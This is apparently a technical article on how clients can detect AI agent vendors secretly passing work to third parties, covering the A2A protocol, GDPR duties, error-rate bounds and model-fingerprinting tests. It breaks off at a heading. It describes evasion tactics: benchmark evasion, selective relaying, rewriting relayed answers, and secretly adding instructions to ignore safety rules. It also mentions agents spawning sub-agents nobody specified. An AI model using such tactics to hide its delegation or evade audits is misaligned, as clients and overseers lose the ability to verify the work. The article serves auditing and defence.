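# Detecting Undisclosed Sub-Delegation by AI Agents from Their Inputs and Outputs

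## What undisclosed sub-delegation is and what a client can observe

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps and can use tools. Companies sell such agents as services. The buyer hands over a task and some files and gets back a result without seeing how the seller produced it. Undisclosed sub-delegation happens when the seller's agent passes some of that work to somebody outside the seller's organisation and nobody tells the buyer.

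Suppose a manufacturing company sends two hundred contracts, some with suppliers and some with its own staff, to a vendor's contract-review agent. For each contract, the agent returns a list of risky clauses and a suggested redraft. The vendor advertises the agent as a legal specialist that it built itself. The agent may review the contracts itself, or it may forward each one to another company's agent and return the reply under the vendor's name. The manufacturer would see much the same thing in either case.

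### What counts and what does not

The *client* is the person or organisation that assigns the work and sees only inputs and outputs. The *vendor agent* is the agent that the client contracted with and the vendor runs. A *sub-delegate* is any further agent, model service or person to whom the vendor agent passes some of the work. The sub-delegation is undisclosed if the sub-delegate is outside the vendor's organisation and the vendor has not told the client. Naming the sub-delegate in the contract counts as disclosure, though it is poor disclosure if the name is in an annex that the client's lawyers never opened.

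The definition does not depend on intent. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes how agents use different sequences of tools on different runs of the same instruction, and how they start sub-agents and split up tasks in ways nobody specified. A vendor's managers may therefore not know where a given contract went, and an agent can do one contract alone and delegate the next.

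The simplest form is relaying, in which the vendor agent forwards the client's request to another provider, perhaps a direct rival, and returns the answer as its own. Cases of this in live services came to light in 2026. The vendor agent may instead hire a third-party agent for one piece of the job, such as checking the staff contracts against employment law, or call an outside service that is not an agent, such as a translation tool or a text-recognition service for scanned pages. It may also delegate to people, so a freelance paralegal who reads the contracts is a sub-delegate just as a language model would be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, counts AI-to-human delegation as a basic case alongside human-to-AI and AI-to-AI.

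Their framework mostly excludes tasks simple enough for a software subroutine. That makes sense for a theory of delegation, but not for a client worried about confidentiality, because a trivial call to a translation service can disclose the whole contract.

Several innocent arrangements resemble sub-delegation from the outside. A vendor may keep the review in-house but split it among its own sub-agents, with one finding clauses and another redrafting them. It may rent servers from a cloud company and tell the client so. Or it may download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run, and operate it on its own machines, so the developer never sees a contract. Model substitution, which is serving a different model from the one advertised, is sub-delegation only if another company runs the substitute.

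### What the A2A protocol shows a client

If the manufacturer uses its own agent to deal with the vendor agent, the two need a common protocol. Google published one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, the project moved to that foundation in August, and more than 150 organisations support it.

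The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents work together using the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their reasoning, plans or tools. Google's version 0.2.1 of the specification already had the same wording. The principle lets competitors' agents cooperate without giving away trade secrets. It also means that a vendor's agent does not have to identify the vendor's suppliers.

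The client's agent fetches a file called an Agent Card from a fixed address on the vendor's website. It sends a message describing the job and, for anything substantial, receives a task identifier. It then tracks the task through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", and collects the results, which the protocol calls artifacts. Ghumare gives the example of a planning agent that hands a route to an unfamiliar vendor's agent, and points out that the protocol does not describe any tools or services the second agent uses internally.

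The Agent Card is a structured text file that must contain a name, a description, a version number, the addresses at which to reach the agent, its protocol features, the file formats it accepts and returns, and a list of skills. It may also contain the provider's name and website, a link to documentation, login requirements and a digital signature. It has no field for the underlying model, sub-agents or suppliers, and the A2A specification advises against including internal implementation details. A vendor can name its suppliers in the free-text description or through an extension, the protocol's mechanism for optional extra data, but it is not required to.

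A valid signature shows that the card came from the provider it names and that nobody has altered it since. The manufacturer can therefore be fairly sure that it is dealing with the vendor, but the signature gives no information about who reads the contracts.

A client could learn of a sub-delegate in one place, the "authorisation required" state. An agent that needs permission to call another agent can put the task into this state, and by default it must then attach a message explaining what it needs. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request further up, creating a chain of paused tasks. But the vendor agent asks the client only when it lacks the credentials itself, so a vendor with its own paid account at the other company never has to ask.

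### Depending on the middle agent's account

A client might accept that its agent uses a supplier and only want to monitor that supplier. Tomašev and colleagues consider a case with three agents, in which A delegates a task to B and B passes part of it to C. Unless A also has a contract with C, the monitoring terms that A agreed with B may not cover C. The agents may use different monitoring protocols, and each link may have its own privacy constraints. B may also not want A to know who its supplier is. Tomašev and colleagues don't explain why, though they note elsewhere that revealing working methods can harm a delegatee's position in the market. One plausible reason is that if A knew who C was, it could contract with C directly and stop paying B's margin.

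When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a cryptographically signed summary of C's performance. Their sample report lists a completed sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and five GPU-hours of computing. A then judges how well B monitors C instead of monitoring C directly. This requires A to trust B's checking, which they suggest a trusted third party certify.

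This arrangement is reasonable when the parties admit that C exists. It is much less useful if B wants to hide C, because B then writes no report on C, and A cannot tell whether B left out a supplier or never used one. The signature establishes who wrote the account, but not whether it is complete. Certification helps only to the extent that the certifier looks for suppliers B has not mentioned.

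Access to B's logs would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a seller of log-analysis software, show that ordinary logs need not reveal under whose instructions an agent took a given action. If no field in the log records which delegation an action belongs to, at least two different assignments of actions to delegations fit the same log, and nobody can recover the right one from the log alone. (Their printed example fails because the two assignments it contrasts pick out the same three actions, but any other division of the six would work.) The result nearly restates its premise, and it doesn't apply to logs that include the missing field, which Mishra and Sharad propose to build. The problem is still a real one. For example, a vendor's log might record forty calls to an outside legal agent in an hour when the vendor was serving ten clients,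 without showing whether any of those calls involved the manufacturer's contracts.

### Why disclosure matters

The contracts contain prices, penalties and salaries, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent give a sub-delegate only the access its sub-task needs. A client who does not know about the sub-delegate cannot ask whether the vendor limited its access in this way.

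Undisclosed sub-delegation can also affect quality and price. The manufacturer presumably tried the agent on a few sample contracts before buying, and that trial loses most of its value if another system does the work a month later. The manufacturer may also be paying a specialist's rate for the output of a cheap general model. If it buys a second opinion from another vendor and both vendors relay to the same model, the two reviews will share blind spots, so their agreement will be weak evidence that either is correct. Sub-delegation can also make it unclear who is responsible for a missed clause. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long delegation chains spread responsibility until it is hard to say who is morally or legally at fault.

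The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies where the files contain personal data, as the staff contracts do. A client who decides why and how to use such data is normally the "controller", and a vendor who handles it on the client's behalf is a "processor". Under Article 28, the processor may not engage another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation, which can be specific or general. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement so that the controller has a chance to object. The processor must also bind the sub-processor to the same data-protection obligations, and remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. Silently forwarding the staff contracts to another company's agent for processing would break the authorisation rule. The GDPR does not cover a supplier contract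 with no personal data in it, so there the manufacturer has to rely on its agreement with the vendor.

### Four different claims

People who suspect a vendor tend to run several accusations together. They need different evidence:

1. The service differs from what the vendor declared.
2. A particular model produced the output.
3. Work or data left the vendor's organisation.
4. A named third party received it.

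In ordinary cases, one of these claims can be true while another is false. If the vendor swaps its own large model for its own small one to save money, the first claim is true and the third is false. If the redrafts come from a well-known open-weight model, the second claim is true, but the vendor may be running that model in its own building. The second claim is stronger evidence for the third when the model's developer doesn't release the weights, because the vendor then has to use the model through somebody's service, though the vendor may have disclosed that service. If freelance paralegals do the review, the third claim is true and there may be no model to identify. The manufacturer could also have good evidence that a contract left the vendor but not know who received it.

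Even if the fourth claim is true, the sub-delegation may have been disclosed. To find out, the client has to read its contract and the vendor's list of suppliers.

### What the client can see

The client can observe the agent's inputs, its outputs and the direct consequences of its actions. Tomašev and colleagues call this black-box monitoring and describe it as common when the agent is a proprietary model or a third-party service. A black-box test uses only queries and the agent's responses, with no access to model weights, logs or internal messages.

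The client can still examine the wording, layout and refusals in the agent's text. It can also observe the agent's actions in places it has access to, such as the order in which the agent opens files in a shared folder. It can see errors, both mistakes in the review and the technical messages that appear when something breaks, and it can time the replies. It knows the price and may receive counts of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that their providers usually charge by. The client may also find traces elsewhere. For instance, a computer that does not belong to the vendor might visit a web address that the client planted in one contract.

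The vendor can influence much of this evidence. In A2A, the timestamps on a task come from the vendor's server, so a client that needs reliable timing should use its own clock. The standard task record has no field for token counts or price, so the client has only the invoice and whatever else the vendor chooses to supply. Traces outside these records are harder for the vendor to alter or remove, because they can arise on machines it does not run.

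A test based on such evidence can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of honest vendors, or of honest test runs, that the test flags. If a hundred vendors do all their own work and the test flags three of them, the rate is 3%. The false-negative rate is the share of undisclosed sub-delegation that the test misses. If a hundred vendors secretly sub-delegate and twenty pass, the rate is 20%. A tester can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. Readers of a published false-positive rate also need to know whether it is per run or per vendor, because an honest vendor tested many times is more likely to be flagged at least once.

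Many tests require a reference endpoint, a service that the tester knows runs the claimed model, typically the developer's own. The tester sends the same questions to the reference endpoint and the suspect service, and looks for differences larger than chance would produce. This suits a vendor who sells plain access to a model. It is harder to apply to the contract-review agent, because the vendor runs its model inside a harness, the software that supplies instructions, tools, memory and rules for retrying. The same model can answer differently inside that harness than at the developer's endpoint, even when no third party is involved, and the manufacturer has no second copy of the vendor's agent that it knows to be free of undisclosed sub-delegation.

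## What inputs and outputs can establish in principle

Suppose the manufacturer keeps a record of everything it can observe while using the contract-review agent. Much of this record is random, because language models usually pick their words partly by chance and network delays vary. The vendor's arrangements therefore determine only the probability of each possible record. Let P0 be the probability distribution over records if the vendor works as declared, and P1 the distribution if it secretly sub-delegates. Every detection method, whether a statistical test or a lawyer's intuition about the prose, is a rule for choosing between P0 and P1 from the record.

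Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) formulate model substitution in nearly this form in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Their null hypothesis, labelled "Honest Provider", is that the service's answers to every prompt have the same distribution as the advertised model's. The alternative is that the distributions differ on some prompts. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the same pair of hypotheses in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. In both papers, the tester can sample from the advertised model, so P0 is available for comparison.

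In practice there are many honest ways to run a model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers choose different sampling temperatures (a setting for how random the word choice is), repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. Its test therefore allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations in each of four experiments, and flags a service only if it returns more odd answers than any of those configurations normally would. Leaving the penalties out of one experiment made the test flag the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of simulated audits. A contract-review agent also has a harness around its model, so the range of honest behaviour is probably much wider.

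### Why the record cannot show where an organisation ends

Even a client with unlimited data could not tell a chain of companies from one company doing the same things:

1. Take any chain in which a vendor agent passes work to a sub-delegate. The distribution of the client's record depends on which programs run, what instructions and inputs they get, how long each step takes, and what the vendor charges.
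2. Imagine a second vendor that has its own copies of all those programs. It runs them in the same order in its own building, adds waiting time to match the network delays, and charges the same prices.
3. Whatever the client sends, its record has the same distribution with either vendor, because ownership of the machines has no effect on anything in step 1.
4. A detection rule uses only the record, so it flags the two vendors equally often. If it catches the chain 95% of the time, it also accuses the single company 95% of the time.

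More queries don't help. A client who initially thought the chain was twice as likely as the in-house copy should still think so after a million replies. The argument also covers human sub-delegates, since the second vendor could employ the same paralegal the first hires as a freelancer.

This argument requires only that an in-house copy be possible, though it may be very unlikely. If the redrafts clearly come from a model that only its developer can run, an in-house copy would require stolen weights, and the manufacturer can reasonably dismiss that possibility. But its reason for doing so is its knowledge of the market for models, which is not in the record.

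Passing a substitution test is therefore no evidence that a vendor kept the contracts in-house. Cai and colleagues ask only whether buyers get the model they paid for, so a vendor that relayed every contract to a rival running exactly the advertised model would meet their definition of an honest provider.

### What else the client needs to know

Each of the four claims needs a premise from outside the record.

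| Claim | What the client must know besides the record |
|---|---|
| The service differs from what the vendor declared | What the declared service produces, under every setting the vendor may honestly choose |
| A particular model produced the output | That no other model, and no imitation of this one, would plausibly produce the same outputs |
| Work or data left the vendor's organisation | That the vendor could not have run the source itself, for example because the developer keeps the weights private |
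| A named third party received it | That only this party could have supplied the source, or could have left a particular trace |

Identifying a closed model does not establish who received the work, because the developer, cloud companies and resellers may all sell access to it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes commercial gateways that offer competing vendors' models through a single endpoint. If the contract-review vendor used one of these, both the gateway's operator and the model's developer would have handled the contracts.

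Hardware can provide some of the missing information. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can give users verifiable evidence of which code and model weights are running there. In their trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed processor handled about 3% fewer tokens per second. The client then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the vendor. This evidence would help establish which model ran, but a sub-delegate can also own a sealed processor, so the client would still need to know who owned the machine.

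### The limit on error rates

When P0 and P1 do differ, the size of the difference limits how accurate any test can be. A detection rule amounts to a set A of records that it flags. Its false-positive rate is P0(A), the probability of a flagged record from an honest vendor, and its false-negative rate is 1 − P1(A). Adding the two gives

false-positive rate + false-negative rate = 1 − [P1(A) − P0(A)].

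The *total variation distance* between P0 and P1 is the largest value the bracket can take over all choices of A. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 1 minus this distance. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if no record could arise under both.

Suppose the manufacturer looks at a single reply and notes only whether it was fast or slow and whether it used the vendor's usual layout.

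| Reply | P0 (as declared) | P1 (sub-delegated) | P1 − P0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, usual layout | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Fast, other layout | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Slow, usual layout | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Slow, other layout | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 |

The best set to flag contains every row with a positive difference, so the distance is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 and the error rates must add up to at least 75%. Flagging every slow reply achieves this, with 30% false positives and 45% false negatives. A client who will accept only 5% false positives can flag just the last row, and then misses 75% of cases. (Neither rate is the chance that a flagged vendor is guilty, which also depends on the base rate.)

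For the chain and its in-house copy, the distance is 0 and the error rates add up to at least 100%, so the client can do no better than guessing at random.

If there are many honest configurations, a test that must protect all of them from false alarms can do no better than the bound for the one closest to P1. This matters when the substitute is a close relative of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* includes simulated audits in which the previous release of a model secretly answered some requests. With 200 ordinary user requests and 10% of them substituted, the test caught the old release in 69% of audits when an outside provider ran it. When the developer's own platform ran the same release, the test caught it in at most 7% of audits, even with 400 requests or with 25% of them substituted. The distance evidently depends on both the model and how a company runs it. Another test might do better,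 because the bound applies to the best possible test and this one may fall short of it.

The client can increase the distance by sending more requests. Zhang and colleagues show that evidence from independent requests adds up, so the error rate of a good test for complete substitution falls exponentially with the number of requests. A long answer helps less reliably because each word depends on the words before it, so its words are not independent pieces of evidence.

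### If the vendor rewrites every answer

A vendor can pass every answer through a final program before returning it, for example to apply a house style. If the program processes answers the same way regardless of who wrote them, it cannot increase the distance between P0 and P1.

Rewriting an agent's answers cannot improve the accuracy of the best test available to the client. A client with the original answers could run the rewriting program on them itself, then apply any test designed for rewritten answers, with the same error rates. Rewriting may also destroy information that the client cannot recover, which can make the best available test less accurate.

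In the table above, if the vendor puts every answer into the usual layout, only speed can distinguish P0 from P1. Slow replies then have probability 0.30 under P0 and 0.55 under P1, so the distance is still 0.25. If the vendor instead leaves the layouts unchanged and delays replies so that they all take the same time, the distance falls to 0.20. If it does both, the distance is 0.

A vendor that rewrites only the relayed answers may reveal the delegation, because the rewriting can leave detectable traces. Rewriting for style also doesn't correct errors of substance. If the sub-delegate tends to miss a certain kind of penalty clause, the clause will still be missing after the rewrite, and a program that could correct every such mistake would have to redo much of the review.

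### When the vendor relays only some requests

So far P1 has stood for a vendor that sub-delegates all the time. Suppose instead that it relays a random share e of requests to an outside source whose answers have distribution Q. For one request,

P1 = (1 − e)P0 + eQ.

P1(A) − P0(A) = e[Q(A) − P0(A)] for any set A, so the distance for one request is e times the distance between P0 and Q. If the vendor relays 1% of requests, the distance is at most 0.01, even if the source writes nothing like the vendor's agent. The false-positive and false-negative rates of any test on a single request then add up to at least 99%, so the client needs many requests. The number depends on whether an honest vendor could also have produced the source's answers.

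The first case is a sign that honest answers never contain. If a share e of requests is relayed and a share q of relayed answers contain the sign, each request has a chance eq of showing it. The chance of not seeing it in n requests is (1 − eq)^n, which is at most exp(−eqn), so the client needs about ln(20)/(eq) requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1% of requests are relayed and 30% of relayed answers contain the sign, that is 3.0/0.003, or about 1,000 requests. The number grows as 1/e. Zhang and colleagues prove the same formula for substitution at model gateways.

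If the sign also appears in a share a of honest answers, a single sighting is weak evidence, and the client has to look for more sightings than honest answers would produce. Over n requests, the expected excess is ne(q − a), while the honest count has a standard deviation of √(na(1 − a)). For the excess to stand out from this variation, n must be some multiple of a(1 − a)/[e²(q − a)²], so the number of requests needed grows as 1/e².

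The table compares the two cases for a sign that appears in 30% of relayed answers. The last column allows 5% false positives and 5% false negatives.

| Share of requests relayed | Requests needed if honest answers never contain the sign | Requests needed if 5% of honest answers contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 84,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8 million |

A client can look for signs that are rarer in honest answers, but those signs may also be rarer in relayed answers. Zhang and colleagues consider a test that raises the alarm at the first sign, and assume that q shrinks in proportion to a^k as the client chooses rarer signs. The number of requests needed then grows as (1/e)^(1/(1 − k)). If k is 0, the sign stays common in relayed answers however rare it is in honest ones, and the number grows as 1/e. If k is one half, it grows as 1/e², and as k approaches 1 it becomes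 impractically large.

The easy case assumes that honest answers never contain the sign, and checking this takes many honest answers. To keep the false-positive rate below 5% over m requests, the client must know that honest answers contain the sign at most 0.05/m of the time. If it examines N honest answers and none contains the sign, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 3,000 clean reference answers (honest answers without the sign) support a test of at most 50 requests, and 10,000 support 166. By the same arithmetic, the test of 1,000 requests needs about 60,000. Without a reference copy of the vendor's agent, the manufacturer may not be able to get any.

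Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show a gap between the formula and a working test. They asked 17 models for strings of random digits, which different models produce with different biases, and mixed the answers to imitate a gateway that relays some requests. For pairs of models that differed enough to pass a preliminary check, a mixed batch looked more suspicious than an unmixed one 95% of the time after about 64 requests if 5% of the answers came from the other model, 32 if 10% did and 16 if 20% did. The number of requests needed was therefore roughly proportional to 1/e, where e is the share relayed. But comparing two batches is easier than fixing an alarm threshold in advance, and the test they would deploy follows the 1/e² rule. They also tried choosing the number of requests to detect 30% relaying 90% of the time, but the tests detected it 73% of the time on average, and only 18%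 of the usable pairs reached the target. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small calibration samples, about 33 answers for each pair.

Other published results look similar but have different assumptions. Zhu and colleagues also derive a sample size that grows as 1/ε², but their ε measures how far the provider has shifted the probabilities of the model's words on every request, not the share of requests relayed. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method can reliably audit a determined provider, but they base this on experiments with the methods of early 2025 rather than a proof. In one experiment, 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the advertised model, and the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service.

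### When the request decides whether the vendor relays it

The formulas for partial delegation assume that the vendor relays requests at random, but a vendor can follow a rule instead. It might relay only contracts of more than fifty pages, because its own model handles long documents badly. If the manufacturer tests the agent with short sample contracts, the vendor processes them all itself.

If every test contract is short, the number of tests makes no difference. The vendor answers each one exactly as an honest vendor would, even if the manufacturer uses earlier answers to choose later contracts. The whole record therefore has the same distribution under P0 and P1, so the distance between them is 0, even if the vendor is relaying 40% of the manufacturer's real contracts.

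Zhu and colleagues define the problem so that the chance of substitution may depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. Cai and colleagues describe a deliberate version, which they call benchmark evasion. The provider recognises likely test questions, for instance by comparing them with known benchmarks, and sends them to the genuine model while a cheaper one handles other requests. Substitution can also be innocent. Cai and colleagues mention providers that reroute requests when a model is overloaded, and a client who tests such a service only at night may never see this happen.

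In the formulas above, e is the share of *test requests* that trigger the rule. If one in a hundred of the manufacturer's test contracts has more than fifty pages, e is 1%, whatever share of its real contracts the vendor relays. A request for random digits would never trigger a rule about long contracts. One remedy is to test on a random sample of real work, which will contain long contracts about as often as the work does. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user conversations as prompts and send each one only once, so that the tests don't stand out from other traffic.

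Random sampling makes the rule apply to some of the tests, but the client can detect relaying only if the relayed answers look different from honest ones. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tried their test on a provider who knows how it works and reroutes the prompts most likely to produce unusual scores. A vendor that knew which sign the client was looking for could also read each relayed answer before returning it and redo in-house any that contained the sign. The client would then never see the sign, even though the vendor had already sent the client's contracts to a third party.

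## Tests that identify a model from its answers

A client has only answers sampled from the distributions P0 and P1, so a practical test has to compare two sets of answers. Researchers have published several such tests since 2024. Nearly all are for people who buy plain access to a named model and suspect that the seller is serving a cheaper one.

### Comparing two batches of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts repeatedly to the suspect service and to a reference endpoint, using the same settings, and measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. Their measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which needs a similarity score for any two answers to the same prompt:

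MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two suspect answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a suspect answer).

Suppose the prompt is "Is this clause high or low risk?" and the similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference endpoint answers "high" 80% of the time and the suspect 30% of the time. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two suspect answers match with probability 0.58, and a reference answer matches a suspect answer with probability 0.38. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50. If the suspect also answered "high" 80% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the MMD would be 0.

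Two long answers are almost never identical, so exact matching would score nearly every pair 0. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, "The clause is risky" and "The clause is harmless" match at three of four positions. This count can miss some differences between models, but in their experiments it needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried.

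An honest service will also differ a little from the reference by chance. To find out how much, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two batches, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this a thousand times. The test flags the service if its real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5%.

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues gave five open-weight models 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, each for up to 50 tokens. They compared each model with an altered version of itself, which either had a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in its word choice) or was quantised (its parameters were stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run). With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Substituting a different model was easier to detect. In a pool of 13 models, the test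 detected every swap except some within the Llama family. It detected about three quarters of those between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The same test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024.

Counting matches by position makes the MMD test sensitive to a single missing character. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it flagged the service in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one place. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

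### Asking each question only once

A test that repeatedly sends the same 25 prompts is easy to evade. The rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, can use ordinary user questions and send each one only once, because the tester does all the repetition on their own machine.

The test requires a local copy of the advertised model and works as follows:

1. Send a prompt once to the suspect service and 100 times to the local copy.
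2. Score all 101 answers by how unexpected their words are to the local copy. At each position, the local copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually uses.
3. Record the share r of local answers that score lower than the suspect's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts.

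If the suspect runs the advertised model, its answer is like one more answer from the local copy, so r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a substitute tends to choose words that the advertised model finds unlikely, the values of r will bunch up near 1. Zhu and colleagues detect such patterns with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n values sorted from smallest, r(1), to largest, r(n), it is

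ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]².

The term in brackets measures how far each value is from where it would be if the values were evenly spread. For four prompts, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of about 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. The service only has to return text, because the ranks come from the local copy.

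Zhu and colleagues evaluated the test by varying a substitute's share of the answers from 0 to 100% and averaging the detection rate over that range. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. Against 4-bit quantised versions of three small open-weight models, the uniformity test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test between 0.21 and 0.63. Against 8-bit versions, which are closer to the original, the uniformity test scored 0.05 for two models, no better than chance, and only 0.13 for the third.

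The test did much better, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90, when the provider ran the right model but secretly added instructions to ignore its safety rules. This result is useful for a client who buys plain model access, but less so for the manufacturer with its contract-review agent, because a vendor's ordinary instructions to its own agent would probably trigger the test too. The test also requires a local copy of the model, so it only works for open-weight models.

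### Obscure facts

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, propose Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, a test meant to tolerate changes in instructions. It uses numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test questions are ones that one model answers the same way every time and other models answer differently. They are harder than asking for the boiling point of water, on which most models agree, but easier than asking about a compound so obscure that a model may give a different number each time. The repeated answer need not be correct, because the test compares answers with those of the reference endpoint, not with the truth.

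Fang and colleagues have the reference endpoint generate facts on subjects such as drug half-lives, chromosome counts and the release years of programming languages. They ask it each question three times, under different randomness settings, and keep the question only if the answers agree. They usually also discard questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. For GPT-5.4, 317 questions remained. One question in their GPT-5.4 sets was the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The stored answer is 126 °C, and any reply within three degrees counts as a match.

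Even an honest endpoint sometimes contradicts its stored answers. When Fang and colleagues repeated the 317 questions, GPT-5.4 gave a conflicting answer to five of them (1.6%). Because one run could understate the true rate, they use a 99% upper confidence bound, which is about 4% for GPT-5.4. They flag a suspect if its number of disagreements would have less than a 5% chance of arising at that rate, which for GPT-5.4 means 20 or more.

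Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. The test flagged all 155 pairings in which the substitute was in the same price tier as the advertised model or a cheaper one. It flagged none of the 16 endpoints when the researchers retested each one against itself. Sixteen trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 17%, but a further 28 retests in September 2026, including newer models, also produced no false alarms. The September audits cost at most $0.67 each, excluding the cost of producing the questions.

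The 155 pairings leave out substitutes that cost more than the advertised model, since a reseller would have little reason to use one. But an agent could easily sub-delegate to a more expensive model. For example, a vendor that advertises its own small model might relay the hardest contracts to a stronger rival. Fang and colleagues also tested the 85 "upgrades" and missed 13, ten of them with GPT-4.1-nano as the advertised model. The test can miss an upgrade because the stronger model correctly answers many of the questions that the weaker one can only just answer.

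The advantage of the method is clearest when the service adds its own instructions. Fang and colleagues ran five models under six configurations, with roles such as financial compliance or medical triage, different temperatures, and sometimes retrieved documents added to the prompt. They compared several tests on 30 honest trials and 60 substitutions:

| Test | Honest trials flagged | Substitutions caught |
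|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Random digits and similar strings (Zhang and colleagues) | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Model Equality Testing. Gao and colleagues assume that both endpoints use the same settings, but here the settings differed, so the test detected a real difference. Fang and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, with some adaptations. Still, the manufacturer would face the same mismatch in settings, because it doesn't know what instructions the vendor gives its agent.

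Fang and colleagues also put their questions to models through three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex. In all four honest set-ups, the answers remained consistent with the model behind the agent. This is encouraging, but they report no trials with a substituted model behind an agent. It's unclear whether a contract-review agent would answer questions about boiling points. With web search, it might return the correct number where the model alone reliably gives a wrong one, and the test would treat the correct answer as a mismatch.

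The fingerprint goes out of date when a provider updates its model. GLM-5's answers differed from its stored answers 4.2% of the time in March and 16.5% of the time by September. An auditor still using the old answers in September would have accused an honest provider.

### One-word answers

When asked to choose at random, models favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner's test uses ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a colour, a city or the result of a coin flip, in four languages, which gives 40 combinations.

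For each combination, Bruckner compares the two services' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the information lost by describing each service's distribution of answers with the average of the two distributions, averaged over the two services. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. In the MMD example, where the services answered "high" 80% and 30% of the time, it would be 0.19.

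Bruckner collected answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. The distance, averaged over the combinations, was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between two different models. The tester flags any service whose distance from the reference exceeds a chosen threshold. The "equal error rate" in the table below is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally common. The query counts assume 15 answers per combination.

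| Combinations used | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

At the best of these settings, the test would wrongly flag about seven in every hundred honest services. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which services to investigate, but not for accusing anyone. The conditions were also favourable, because each honest comparison was between two halves of a single collection run, with the same mix of providers in each half.

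The test was less able to tell models apart when Bruckner compared the same model at two different providers. A different-model pair was further apart than a same-model pair 88% of the time, down from 97%. Ten of the 34 same-model pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner regards these ten as the kind of deployment that the test should flag, but they could equally be false alarms. Nobody can tell which without knowing what each provider was running.

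The method also requires direct answers. Bruckner excluded models with a hidden reasoning phase that the user can't switch off, because an answer given after reasoning comes from a different process. The study also excluded multi-agent pipelines. The contract-review agent could well fall into both groups.

### Style and self-description

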